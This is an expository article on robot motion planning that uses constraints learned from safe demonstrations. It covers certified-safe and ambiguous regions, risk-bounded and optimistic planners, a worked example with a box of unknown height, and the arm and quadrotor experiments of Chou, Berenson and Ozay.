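# Planning only through states that demonstrations certify as safe: feasibility, cost and risk

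## The planning problem and the three regions

In learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics, a robot works from recordings of a task done well, often by a person, instead of from rules written by an engineer. Suppose a robot arm has a few recordings in which someone guided it across a kitchen with a full cup of coffee, without spilling any or bumping into anyone. It now has to carry a cup from a cupboard to a table, but it cannot simply replay a recording, because none begins at that cupboard or ends at that table. It needs a new plan that respects limits nobody wrote down, such as how far the cup may tilt and how close the arm may come to a person.

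Researchers usually treat such a job as a constrained optimisation problem. A task consists of a start, a goal and a cost, which is a number to be kept small, such as path length or energy. The state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, such as its seven joint angles. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and control into the next state. A constraint divides states into allowed and forbidden ones, usually through a function g(x, θ), where state x is allowed if g(x, θ) ≤ 0 and forbidden if g(x, θ) > 0. The symbol θ stands for the constraint's parameters, such as the positions of the six faces of a box-shaped obstacle. A constraint can also apply to anything else computable from the motion, such as the angle of the hand or the thrust of a motor.

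*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the problem in the form that most later work follows. The learner knows the cost function, the dynamics, and each task's start and goal, but not the constraint. Learning the constraint is worthwhile because it stays the same across tasks, so a tilt limit inferred from one task holds on the next. In the 2018 paper, a demonstration is a recorded trajectory that reaches its goal, breaks no constraint, and has a cost at most 1 + δ times that of the lowest-cost allowed trajectory, for some known δ. Later papers often require only local optimality, meaning that no small change to the trajectory would lower its cost without breaking a constraint.

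### How safe recordings carry information about danger

If the demonstrator really was safe, every state in a recording is allowed. This alone doesn't show where the forbidden states begin. Information about them comes from assuming that the demonstrator was also trying to minimize cost.

One source is the set of lower-cost trajectories that the demonstrator did not take. If another motion obeys the dynamics, joins the same start to the same goal and costs less than an optimal demonstration, only the unknown constraint can explain why the demonstrator did not take it, so at least one of its states must be forbidden. (If the demonstration is only near-optimal, this holds only for trajectories whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.) Chou and colleagues measured how much this adds on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle. Without data, there are 2²⁵ possible obstacles,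 about 33.5 million. Four demonstrations, used only as evidence that the visited cells are safe, left 256. Adding the lower-cost paths left three, and no further demonstration could have separated those three, because no task on that grid has a lower-cost path through just one of the two undecided cells. A long trajectory does not show which of its states is forbidden, so the 2018 method also varies short stretches of a demonstration and holds the rest fixed. Recent work still uses lower-cost alternatives. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random inputs and keeps the lower-cost results as examples of violations, and Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, perturb the demonstrator's controls inside a learned model and keep the perturbations that appear to improve on the original.

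The other source is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies under mild technical assumptions. Each constraint has a multiplier at each moment, which can be positive only where the trajectory touches the constraint's boundary. Similarly, a string pulled taut around a table leg bends only where the leg pushes back. Where straightening a path would have lowered its cost but the path still bends, the conditions locate a point of contact, which Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, call a tight state. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, used the conditions to avoid having to sample lower-cost trajectories, which is hard for robots with complicated dynamics, but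 the resulting inference can be weaker. In one of their two-dimensional examples, a wall of zero thickness could explain every bend in the demonstrations, and the method could not certify any area as safe or unsafe. A demonstration that never touches the boundary is even less informative. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) lists contact with the constraint among its sufficient conditions for identifying a parameter, and observes that several constraints can in general explain the same behaviour.

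### Certified-safe, certified-unsafe and ambiguous states

So the usual result of learning is a set of constraints, often an infinite one. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, write F_θ for the consistent constraints, that is, all values of θ within an assumed family that could explain the demonstrations. Two regions follow directly. The certified-safe region G_s contains the states that every consistent constraint allows:

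G_s = ⋂ { x : g(x, θ) ≤ 0 }, with the intersection over all θ in F_θ.

The certified-unsafe region G_¬s contains the states that every consistent constraint forbids:

G_¬s = ⋂ { x : g(x, θ) > 0 }, with the intersection again over all θ in F_θ.

Everything left over is the ambiguous region, where at least one consistent constraint allows the state and at least one forbids it. (The 2020 paper works with a slightly larger "possibly-unsafe" set, which also includes G_¬s.)

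The coffee cup is a simple example. Let the family be "the tilt must not exceed θ degrees", and suppose the largest tilt in any demonstration was 10 degrees. Then θ is at least 10. Suppose also that an optimal demonstrator did not use an available motion that had a lower objective value and a largest tilt of 25 degrees. Then θ is below 25. Tilts up to 10 degrees are certified safe, tilts of 25 degrees or more are certified unsafe, and those in between are ambiguous. If the KKT conditions implied that the 10-degree tilt was at the limit, θ would equal 10 and no tilts would be ambiguous.

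The arm may never have held the cup at exactly 4 degrees, so the certificate that 4 degrees is safe comes entirely from the assumed family. The 2018 method assumed no shape for the constraint, only a grid of cells, and could certify a cell as safe only if a demonstration had passed through it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, replaced the grid with parametric shapes such as boxes, which made it possible to certify whole volumes between and beyond the recorded paths. To classify a state, their program adds the requirement that the state be forbidden and searches for a θ that still fits the data. If there is none, the state is certified safe. If no θ fits when the state is instead required to be allowed, it is certified unsafe. A state that passes neither test is ambiguous. With the family held fixed, new demonstrations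 can only remove members of F_θ, so the two certified regions can grow but never shrink.

### What the word "guaranteed" depends on

G_s is safe because the true constraint explains the demonstrations, and so belongs to F_θ, and every member of F_θ allows every state in G_s. The only step in doubt is the claim that the true constraint belongs to F_θ. It fails if the true constraint lies outside the assumed family, if the demonstrator was not as safe and economical as the learner supposed, or if the learner has the dynamics wrong.

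The 2019 paper shows that the guarantee holds if the assumed family of shapes is richer than necessary, but not if it is too simple. Suppose the true obstacle is a union of three boxes. A learner that allows for five boxes keeps the guarantee but certifies smaller regions, since more shapes fit the data, while a learner that allows for only two loses the guarantee. In Chou and colleagues' test with a U-shaped obstacle, two boxes were enough to fit the data after the second demonstration, and the learner marked some safe ground as unsafe. The error went away once a third demonstration made a third box necessary. Demonstrations alone can never establish that the family is rich enough, because part of the true constraint may lie where no demonstration touched it, so someone has to supply an upper bound on the constraint's complexity from outside the data. One way round this is to keep the new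 policy within the convex hull of demonstrated behaviour, an approach that *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) mentions among earlier work.

The method assumes optimal demonstrations, which people may not provide. In the 2020 paper on cost uncertainty, Chou and colleagues say they cannot in general prove the certified regions correct for suboptimal demonstrations, because nobody has a general rule for converting excess cost into a degree of violation of the KKT conditions. They report that the regions still tended to err on the cautious side in practice. The learner also needs to know roughly what the demonstrator was minimising. When they let two cost weights take negative values, both certified regions came out empty, because the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path longer and no obstacle was needed to explain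 the detours. A much larger cost family, with twenty parameters that all penalised length, did no harm. This kind of uncertainty can leave the planner less room to move, but it does not produce false certificates. Confidently assuming the wrong cost is worse, because it can exclude the true constraint from F_θ.

Dynamics matter because only trajectories the robot can perform count as lower-cost alternatives. Sampling those trajectories needs only an accurate simulator, whereas the KKT conditions need derivatives of the dynamics. Two papers from October 2026 use a learned dynamics model instead. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to a single demonstration per robot and then estimated the position of a hidden barrier whose true value was −3.0. They obtained −2.98 for a simulated runner and −2.05 for a four-legged robot, and they associate the larger error with demonstrations that satisfied the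 KKT conditions less well. That error happened to be cautious, ruling out ground that was allowed, but an equal error in the other direction would have allowed forbidden ground. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, bound the error in the learned thresholds in terms of the errors in perception and in the learned dynamics. Both methods return a single best estimate of the constraint, so neither yields a certified-safe region in the sense above.

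A constraint learned from one robot's demonstrations may also be wrong for a different robot. Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations are not enough to distinguish the states where failure has happened from the larger set of states where failure has become inevitable, because a demonstrator avoids both. For example, failure is inevitable for a car two metres from a tree at full speed. The paper also shows that a common type of learning algorithm recovers the larger set, whose size depends on how well the demonstrator's vehicle brakes and steers. The learned constraint would therefore be too small for a lorry with a longer stopping distance.

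### Three ways to plan, and how to compare them

A certified planner accepts a trajectory only if it lies entirely in G_s. Given the assumptions above, its plans cannot violate the constraint if the robot follows them accurately. But the planner may find no acceptable plan, because G_s can be "tiny or disconnected", as Chou and colleagues point out in the uncertainty-aware paper. If the start and goal lie in separate pieces of G_s, every trajectory between them must leave G_s.

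A risk-bounded planner may enter the ambiguous region if the probability of a violation anywhere along the trajectory stays below a limit ε. To calculate this probability, it needs a constraint belief, which is a probability distribution over F_θ. In the simplest version, the designer chooses a distribution over all θ in advance, and every θ that cannot explain the demonstrations is then removed. Such a planner often has contingency plans, prepared in advance in case the current plan turns out to be unsafe or blocked. Some systems also keep a fallback controller, a behaviour known to be safe, such as standing still, for when they find no acceptable plan.

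An optimistic planner stays out of G_¬s and treats the ambiguous region as free. It replans when it encounters a violation or a blocked path. The cost-uncertainty paper suggests avoiding only G_¬s as a fallback when the certified-safe region is too small, though the resulting trajectory is then guaranteed only to be "not definitely unsafe".

Any plan that a certified planner accepts is also allowed for a risk-bounded planner with the same belief, and any plan allowed for a risk-bounded planner (with ε below 1) is also allowed for an optimistic one. The optimistic planner's best plan therefore never has a higher planned cost than the other two planners' best plans. Its actual cost can be higher than planned, however, because the robot must detour if it runs into an obstacle.

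For that reason the comparison needs four quantities: whether a plan exists, the task cost, the number of violations, and success on new tasks. Any one of them alone can mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested several learning methods in simulated mazes, from 20 starting points each. In one maze, a planner using the map learned by a method called SMODICE scored better on task cost than a planner with the true map, but it did so by cutting through forbidden ground in 17.5% of its time steps. In another maze, the imitation method IQ-Learn violated the constraint in only 0.1% of time steps but reached the goal from just 5 of the 20 starts. Even the planner with the true map broke the constraint in 3.2% of time steps there, because the controller that followed its path clipped corners. A count of violations therefore includes steering errors as well as errors about the constraint.

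Succeeding on a new task means reaching a new goal from a new start, sometimes under a new cost. If the constraint and the robot stay the same, G_s can be reused without further learning, but the new start or goal may lie outside it.

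## A worked example: one obstacle whose top edge was never shown

Whether a new start and goal can be joined inside the certified-safe region depends on geometry, which can be worked through by hand in a constructed example with one obstacle. A robot, treated as a point, moves in a room with its floor at y = 0 and its ceiling at y = 6. It has to take the shortest path from (0, 5) to (10, 5), but a box is in the way. Demonstrations have established that the box's left side is at x = 4, its right side at x = 6 and its bottom at y = 2. None of them went over the box, so the height t of its top edge is unknown. Given the data and the designer's prior, t is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 7. If t is above 6, the box reaches the ceiling and the robot cannot go over it. The robot may slide along an edge but may not cross it.

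The layout resembles one in Chou and colleagues' uncertainty-aware paper, where a single demonstration revealed the left, right and bottom edges of a box but not the top. The numbers here are invented.

All the consistent constraints are boxes with the same sides and the same bottom, so the tallest one contains all the others. The certified-safe region is everything outside the tallest box, which is the space to the left of x = 4, the space to the right of x = 6, and the strip below y = 2 that joins them. The part of the box between y = 2 and y = 3 is certified unsafe, and the part from y = 3 to the ceiling is ambiguous.

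### Three routes

The shortest certified route goes down to the corner at (4, 2), along the bottom of the box and up again. Its length is 5 + 2 + 5 = 12, and it is safe whatever t is.

The straight route at y = 5 has length 10. It is safe only if t is at most 5, which has probability (5 − 3)/4 = 1/2.

A third route climbs to the ceiling at (4, 6), follows it to (6, 6) and comes back down. Its length is 2 + 2√17, or about 10.25. It is safe if t is at most 6, which has probability 3/4.

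All the ambiguous states on the ceiling route are safe together or unsafe together, because they all depend on the same t. Someone who split the route into 20 points and treated them as independent risks of 1/4 each would get a 0.3% chance of safety instead of 75%. Nor does a uniform prior over t make every ambiguous point equally risky. The chance that a point in the column is free rises from 0 at y = 3 to 3/4 at the ceiling. (With one unknown edge this is mental arithmetic, but for real robots the same probability takes a purpose-built optimisation.)

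For a risk-bounded planner, a path that crosses the column at height h is acceptable if (h − 3)/4 is at least 1 − ε, so the lowest acceptable height is 7 − 4ε. The best planned length is therefore:

- 12, if ε is below 1/4
- 2 + 2√(16 + (2 − 4ε)²), if ε is between 1/4 and 1/2
- 10, if ε is 1/2 or more.

Almost all of the saving comes when ε reaches 1/4, which shortens the plan by 1.75. A designer who picked ε = 0.2 would still get exactly the certified plan. Raising ε from 1/4 to 1/2 shortens the plan by only another 0.25, and the resulting plan has twice the risk of the ceiling route.

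### Closing the lower route

Now suppose a known wall fills the space between the floor and the bottom of the box. The certified-safe region splits into two pieces, one on each side, and no certified plan exists. Any path to the goal has to cross the column above the box. It is safe only if t is no higher than the path's lowest point there, and that point can't be above the ceiling, so no path is safe with probability greater than 3/4. The ceiling route achieves 3/4, so the smallest achievable ε is 1/4, and a planner with a stricter limit finds no plan. For this situation, Chou and colleagues include a version of their planner that searches for the smallest ε that allows a plan.

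In general, the start and goal must lie in the same connected part of G_s, because a continuous path cannot cross between separate parts without leaving G_s. A planner that checks only waypoints can miss a violation of this condition. If its steps can be 2 units long, it can place consecutive waypoints at x = 4 and x = 6, find both in G_s, and certify a path straight through the box.

The planner's approximation of G_s may also be more fragmented than G_s itself. In the example, the union of all possible boxes is itself a box, so the region is easy to describe. With several unknown edges, the union is usually some other shape, and the faster of the two methods that Chou and colleagues gave in 2019 replaces it with the smallest box that encloses it. This is safe, but it excludes some states that were certified as safe, which could include a narrow corridor.

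Connection is necessary but not sufficient, because the robot's dynamics must also permit the path. Now the lower route is open again, but the robot is a small aircraft that always flies forward and can climb or descend at most 1 unit for every 2 it advances. It can descend only to y = 3 by x = 4, so it cannot get under the box. G_s is connected and contains a path of length 12, but this aircraft has no certified plan. It can still fly the ceiling route, with the same 1/4 risk.

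Research on safe exploration, where a robot starts with a small set of safe states and enlarges it by taking measurements, formalizes this condition. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) requires that the robot can safely reach a state from the known safe set and safely return, because some safe states can be reached only through an unsafe one and others have no safe action leading out. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes unconnected patches of safe states as islands, and its algorithm avoids searching for them by growing the safe set outwards from its edges, one return path at a time. If motion is partly random, a return path that works on average is not enough, so *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) keeps only states from which some choice of actions leads back despite the randomness.

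The robots in these papers need return paths because they keep exploring. A robot that makes one delivery can do without them, unless it may have to turn back. Narrow connections are also a problem. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) assumes that the interior of the region is connected around each boundary point, which rules out pieces that meet only at a corner. It also notes that full exploration cannot be guaranteed for a system that cannot steer arbitrarily close to the boundary. The ceiling route would fail such a condition at t = 6, where the gap has no height.

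### A plan for every obstacle but none for all of them

With the lower route walled off, the task may be impossible. If t is above 6, no route exists, even for a planner that knows t. A certified planner that refuses the task is right in that quarter of cases and gives up a feasible task in the rest.

A planner can also fail when every consistent constraint leaves a safe path. Suppose we replace the wall and the box with a block 4 units high that either stands on the floor, filling the column up to y = 4, or hangs from the ceiling, filling it down to y = 2. The straight route at y = 5 is free if the block stands, and the route of length 12 is free if it hangs. But a safe path must stay at or above y = 4 throughout the column in the first case and at or below y = 2 in the second, so no path is safe in both. If the two cases are equally likely, the smallest achievable ε is 1/2, even though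 a robot that could see the block would never fail.

Researchers in automated planning call this conformant planning. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that works from every possible initial state, and certified planning fits the definition if θ counts as part of the initial state. A survey, *Answer Set Planning* (2022), gives the example of a security robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is closed but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window but unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases. A robot that can check the window first can flip the lock only if needed.

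Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study the same gap in a general model of decisions with random outcomes, where the robot is in one of finitely many environments and doesn't know which. The environment stays the same throughout. They compare the success rate a strategy can guarantee in every environment with its average success rate under a prior. They prove that the best guaranteed rate equals the best average rate under the least favourable prior. For the block, that prior is 50:50. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two routes succeeds half the time wherever the block is, and no strategy has a higher average success rate under the 50:50 prior.

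They also prove that if the prior gives every environment some probability, a strategy succeeds with probability 1 under the prior exactly when it succeeds with probability 1 in each environment. So certainty depends on which constraints are possible and not on how likely each one is. (With a continuous unknown such as t, probability 1 still leaves room for exceptions of probability zero.)

### What further demonstrations can change

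When new demonstrations shrink F_θ, every θ that remains still allows the states that all θ in the old set allowed, so every previously certified trajectory stays certified. The planner minimises the same cost over at least as many trajectories, so the best certified cost for a given task can only fall or stay the same. Separate pieces of the certified region can merge, but no piece can split. Chou and colleagues proved the corresponding lemma for certified-unsafe states in 2019.

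In the original room, a demonstration that passes over the box at height 5.5 rules out every t above 5.5 and reduces the best certified length from 12 to about 10.06. In the room with the wall, the same demonstration would join the two pieces, so the previously impossible task would have a certified path.

A risk-bounded planner has no such guarantee, and the cost of its plan can rise when a demonstration is added. Suppose an optimal demonstrator travels from (0, 5) to (10, 5) and goes under the box. If t were 6 or less, going over would have cost at most 10.25, and the demonstrator would have done that instead, so t must be above 6. The certified plan still costs 12, while the risk-bounded plan with ε = 1/4 rises from 10.25 to 12. This increase is not an error, because the planner had accepted a risk of up to 1/4 that its shorter plan would hit the box, and the new demonstration shows that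 it would have.

The argument holds only if the demonstrations are valid and the family of constraints stays fixed. A larger family can enlarge F_θ, and in the 2019 test with the U-shaped obstacle, coverage (how closely the certified regions matched the true ones) dropped when the learner used three boxes instead of two. If the worked example allowed for a second box of unknown position, the strip under the first box would remain certified only where the demonstrations ruled out the second box.

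### Trying the short way, or finding out first

So far each plan has been fixed before the robot sets out. If the lower route is open, the robot could also try the ceiling route first and go under the box if the way is blocked. With probability 3/4 it gets through and travels 10.25 units. Otherwise it runs into the box at (4, 6) after 4.12 units, slides 4 units down the side, and travels the remaining 2 + 5 units, 15.12 in total. The expected length is 0.75 × 10.25 + 0.25 × 15.12, or about 11.47 units, with 0.25 expected contacts.

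This saves an average of 0.53 units of travel over the certified route but causes one contact in every four trips. It is worth doing only if a contact is less bad than about 2.1 extra units of travel. That may well be true for a padded robot and a cardboard box, but it is not true for a hot drink and a person's arm.

The saving also depends on where the robot can resume. Chou and colleagues use a graph model called the Blindfolded Traveler's Problem, in which a robot that finds an edge blocked must return to the start of that edge. If the whole ceiling route were a single edge, the robot would have to return to (0, 5), and the expected length would be 12.75, worse than the certified route. Adding a point at (4, 6) to the graph brings the expected length back to 11.47.

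The same paper proposes choosing the plan with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety. The ratios here are 12 for the certified route, about 13.7 for the ceiling route and 20 for the straight one, so the rule selects the certified route and misses the small saving. The ratio leaves out the cost of a failed attempt, which is fairly low here.

The general form of try-and-turn-back is the Canadian Traveller Problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991, according to *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015). A traveller wants the shortest trip through a road network where some roads may be blocked, and learns whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, so exact solutions are impractical for large networks. In small cases, the choice between routes can be close. *Exploring the Consequences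 of IED Deployment with a Generalized Linear Model Implementation* (2010), which is about roads that bombs may have closed, compares a guaranteed route of length 2 with a gamble whose length is 1.5 or 2.4 with equal probability. The gamble averages 1.95, slightly shorter than the guaranteed route. Elsewhere the same paper gives the longer trip as 2.6, which would raise the gamble's average to 2.05 and make the guaranteed route shorter.

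Learning t before departure is better than either. If t is at most 5, the robot goes straight, and the path length is 10. If t is between 5 and 6, it passes just over the top edge, and the length averages 10.08. If t is above 6, it goes underneath, and the length is 12. The expected length is 5 + 2.52 + 3, or about 10.52, with no contacts. For a robot that would otherwise take the certified route, the information is worth up to 1.48 units of length per trip. A camera or another demonstration might supply it. Qiu and colleagues have a method for choosing a start and goal that make the demonstrator's path bend around the part of the boundary where the learner is least certain.

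### How much depends on the prior

The demonstrations give no reason to treat all values of t between 3 and 7 as equally likely. Chou and colleagues compared a uniform prior with one whose density is proportional to the product of the box's side lengths, which favours large obstacles. They planned for a range of starts and goals around the box with the unknown top, and the second prior led to more cautious plans. They drew the trajectories for comparison but gave no numbers for cost or safety. Their planner can integrate both priors exactly over boxes, which makes the priors convenient to compute with but is little evidence of how tall obstacles really are.

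In the worked example the width is fixed, so the second prior has a density proportional to the height t − 2. The chance that t is at most h becomes ((h − 2)² − 1)/24. The straight route is now safe with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the ceiling route with probability 5/8 instead of 3/4. In the room with the wall, the smallest achievable ε rises from 1/4 to 3/8. For comparison, we add an optimistic planner that heads straight for the goal, follows the side of the box up if it runs into the box, and goes under only if it reaches the ceiling. The expected lengths change as follows:

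| Strategy | Length, uniform prior | Contacts | Length, prior favouring large boxes | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified route under the box | 12.00 | 0 | 12.00 | 0 |
| Try the ceiling, go under if blocked | 11.47 | 0.25 | 12.08 | 0.38 |
| Optimistic: go straight, then feel upwards | 11.64 | 0.50 | 12.42 | 0.67 |
| Learn t first | 10.52 | 0 | 10.78 | 0 |

Under the uniform prior, both gambles are shorter on average than the certified route. Under the other prior, both are longer and have more contacts. Trying the ceiling shortens the route on average only if the chance of getting through is above about 64%. That chance is above the threshold under the uniform prior and below it under the other.

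The range of the prior matters as much as its shape. If the prior were still uniform but t could go up to 8 instead of 7, the chance of getting through would be 60%, and trying the ceiling would again be longer than the certified route. The demonstrations can't show which upper limit is right, because none of them reached that part of the wall. The certified planner would return the same route for any upper limit above 6. But it still depends on what the designer treats as possible, because an upper limit of 6 would have certified the ceiling route.

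Bordais and Raskin prove in a lemma that, for finitely many environments, the best achievable probabilities of success under two priors differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the priors. The same bound holds here with an integral in place of the sum, and it comes to 1/6. The straight route's chance of safety changes by exactly 1/6, and the ceiling route's by 1/8. A designer who knows only that the right prior is within 1/6 of the uniform one can therefore place the ceiling route's chance of safety, 75% under the uniform prior, only between about 58% and 92%. That range includes the 64% at which the decision changes.

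## The first certified planners, on a robot arm and a quadrotor

A drawing was enough to find the certified-safe region in the room with the unknown top edge. But the constraint on a robot arm that serves drinks can have fifteen unknown numbers, and nobody can draw or list all the combinations that fit the demonstrations. Between 2018 and 2020, Chou, Berenson and Ozay worked out how a planner can use the set of these combinations without listing them.

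The 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues only recovered the constraint. They assumed each grid cell in turn was safe and checked whether any obstacle map still fitted the data. If none did, the cell was certified unsafe. A grid of G cells needs at most G checks, which can run in parallel, but G grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their 2019 method replaced the grid with parametric shapes and handled a six-dimensional constraint on a robot arm's hand. They noted that a planner could use the resulting volumes to produce guaranteed-safe trajectories, but they did not plan any. A journal version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), combined the two methods and planned new paths on two small maps. In early 2020, the paper on cost uncertainty planned new motions for models of a 7-joint arm and a quadrotor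 (a four-rotor drone).

### Querying states and boxes

The planner uses the query described earlier, which certifies a state as safe if no θ that explains the demonstrations forbids it. In the 2020 version, θ explains a demonstration if it satisfies the demonstration's KKT conditions, so the query searches over θ and all the multipliers at once. If the forbidden region is a union of boxes, this search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The 0–1 variables record which side of each box a demonstrated state lies on and which faces it touches.

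One query settles one state, and a region contains infinitely many. So Chou and colleagues also solve for a whole box around a chosen centre q. The solver now picks both θ and a point p, and its problem is to

minimise ε, subject to: θ explains every demonstration; |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i; g(p, θ) > 0.

The answer is the distance from q to the nearest point that any consistent constraint forbids (measured by the largest difference in a single coordinate). Every point closer to q than that is certified safe.

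In the worked example, a query at (5, 1), under the middle of the box, gives ε = 1, because the forbidden ground starts just above (5, 2). That certifies the square between x = 4 and x = 6 from the floor up to y = 2. Queries at (2, 2), (2, 4), (8, 2) and (8, 4) each give ε = 2, which certifies four more squares. Together, the five squares cover the whole certified-safe region between the start and the goal. If G_s had slanted or curved edges, the squares would leave slivers of it uncovered, and the planner would work with a slightly smaller region.

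The boxes can be computed before planning starts. Most motion planners already call a collision checker at every state they consider, and here the checker only has to test whether the state lies in one of the stored boxes, which takes two comparisons per dimension for each box. The guarantee covers only the states that the planner tests. If the planner also required consecutive states to share a box, the straight line between them would be certified too, because a box contains every line segment between its points. This would close the gap between waypoints described earlier.

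The planner can instead run the query each time it reaches a new state. This is slower, but it works for some constraints where the box calculation does not. The reason is that a curved constraint can be linear in θ when p is fixed, but not when the solver must also find p.

The assumed family also affects whether the certified region can split into pieces. If the *forbidden* set is a box, as in the room, it can. If the *allowed* set is a box, such as a range of permitted positions and tilts for a hand, then the certified-safe region is an intersection of boxes, which is again a box and always connected. (The joint angles that put the hand there may still form separate groups.)

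### New starts and goals: a constraint compared with a penalty

The more common way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward or penalty that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. In the journal version, Chou and colleagues show how a penalty can fail on a new task. Their map is 8 cells wide and 3 high, with a wall along the middle row except for a gap at the left end. Each move adds 1 to the total that the planner minimises. The single demonstration starts below the wall, in the fifth column, and goes through the gap to a goal directly above the start, which takes 10 moves instead of the 2 needed without the wall.

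A penalty of 9 on the wall cell in between is enough to explain the detour, because crossing there would save only 8 moves. Cells nearer the gap need a smaller penalty. One penalty function that fits the demonstration rises from 3 at both ends of the wall to 9 in the middle. If the robot instead starts in the bottom right-hand corner, going round takes 13 moves and going through the wall takes 5. Crossing then saves 8 moves and adds a penalty of 3, so the best path under this penalty function goes through the wall.

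Chou and colleagues report that their method marks the whole wall as unsafe, and that a path planned with it goes around the wall. Strictly, the path only avoids the region certified as unsafe. A planner restricted to states certified as safe could not start from the corner, because the corner lies off the demonstrated route and a grid certifies only visited cells. Planning from new starting points requires a family of shapes that extends certificates beyond the recorded paths.

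On the second map, two demonstrations around a square obstacle were enough to identify the square exactly, so every allowed state was certified safe and the new paths avoided the obstacle. A penalty of 0.15 per forbidden state also explained the two demonstrations, but some of the new paths planned with that penalty crossed the obstacle.

### The bartender, the glassware and the buildings

The 2020 paper has three planning experiments on larger systems. In the first, a 7-joint arm carries a drink to a customer at a bar, either from a cabinet or from another bartender. The arm has to keep the drink level, avoid the bar top and the cabinet, and stay out of a box of personal space around the customer. People gave the demonstrations by moving the arm in virtual reality. The whole arm has to avoid the furniture, so the learner tracks 18 points on the arm at every moment. The older method, which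 samples lower-cost trajectories, couldn't handle that many points and never learned that the bar top and the cabinet were forbidden. The KKT method recovered the entire constraint. Chou and colleagues then extracted boxes of certified-safe space and passed them to CBiRRT, a planner that grows random trees of motions from the start and the goal.

In the second experiment, the arm moves a heavy object near some glassware and must keep the object outside an elliptical cylinder. The boxes are not available for this shape, so the query ran inside the planning loop of STOMP, a planner that improves a path by trying random variations of it. In the third, a quadrotor carries a delicate payload between two buildings, with unknown limits on its position, tilt, rate of rotation and control inputs. Here an optimiser produced the demonstrations. The learner began with one box for the buildings and added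 a second when no single box could explain the demonstrations. The demonstrator's cost weights were also unknown, except that each lay between 0.01 and 3.

| Task | Demonstrations | Unknown constraint parameters | Share of allowed space certified | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, bartender | 5 | 15 | all | 17.2 s to fit; 12 to 16 s per query |
| Arm, glassware | 2 | an ellipse | all | 0.07 s per query; 2 and 6 min per plan |
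| Quadrotor, buildings | 6 | 23 | shown only as graphs | 19.4 s to fit; 27 to 43 s per query |

Query times explain the choice between stored boxes and live queries. At 0.073 seconds per query, about 1,600 queries fit into two minutes of planning. The bartender's queries take 12 seconds or more each, so 1,600 of them would take over five hours, and it makes sense to run a modest number in advance and store the results.

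These experiments showed that the whole method works, from recording human demonstrations to planning new motions on a constraint with many dimensions. They give little evidence of what a planner loses by being cautious, because the demonstrations in both arm tasks determined the whole constraint, so a certified planner could use exactly the same states as a planner that knew the true constraint. The paper shows pictures of the new trajectories but doesn't report how many starts and goals were tried or how often planning succeeded. The effect of caution could be measured later, in the quadrotor maze of the uncertainty-aware paper, where part of the constraint stayed unknown.

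The 2019 recovery experiments had a similar outcome. With seven computed demonstrations, the certified-safe region for the arm's hand matched the allowed region exactly, and with five human ones it matched closely. Two demonstrations were enough for a quadrotor's limits on angular velocity. But Chou and colleagues acknowledge that they picked demonstrations that were informative about the constraint. When they used 35 random starts and goals around the U-shaped obstacle instead of six chosen ones, coverage grew more slowly. The random demonstrations certified more of the safe region, because they covered more of it, and less of the obstacle, because many never came near it. A robot that learns from whatever recordings are available is closer to the random case.

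### What safe demonstrations can reveal

Any allowed state can in principle be certified safe, because some demonstration could pass through it. No demonstration enters a forbidden state, so more demonstrations do not always reveal more of the forbidden region. For a grid, Chou and colleagues prove that demonstrations can certify a forbidden state as unsafe only if it lies within one step length of the obstacle's boundary. A state can be identified as the reason a lower-cost trajectory is unsafe only if all the other states on that trajectory are known to be safe, so it has to be one step away from a safe state. If the robot moves at most 0.5 units per step, demonstrations can't certify anything deeper than 0.5 units inside an obstacle. As the time step shrinks to zero, they can certify only the obstacle's surface.

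Knowing this outer layer would be enough for a planner, because a robot that starts on safe ground and moves one step length at a time cannot reach the middle of an obstacle without landing in the layer. But the layer usually has gaps. If the cost is path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it gives no information about what lies beside it. In the 2018 test with a U-shaped obstacle, no number of demonstrations could certify the cells along the middle of its long straight sides as unsafe, because no shorter path between any start and goal has just one state there.

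The robot's dynamics cause further gaps. The learner needs at least one other trajectory that the robot could have taken in the same time. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, the demonstration reveals no forbidden states. A car with a limited turning rate has far fewer alternative trajectories than a point that can move in any direction, and they are harder to find.

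The quadrotor has the same difficulty. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner that assumes demonstrations are globally optimal can certify at least as many unsafe states as one that assumes they are only locally optimal, provided it has every lower-cost trajectory. But with the samples they could obtain for the quadrotor, the method that assumed global optimality learned less about the buildings than the KKT method, which assumes only local optimality.

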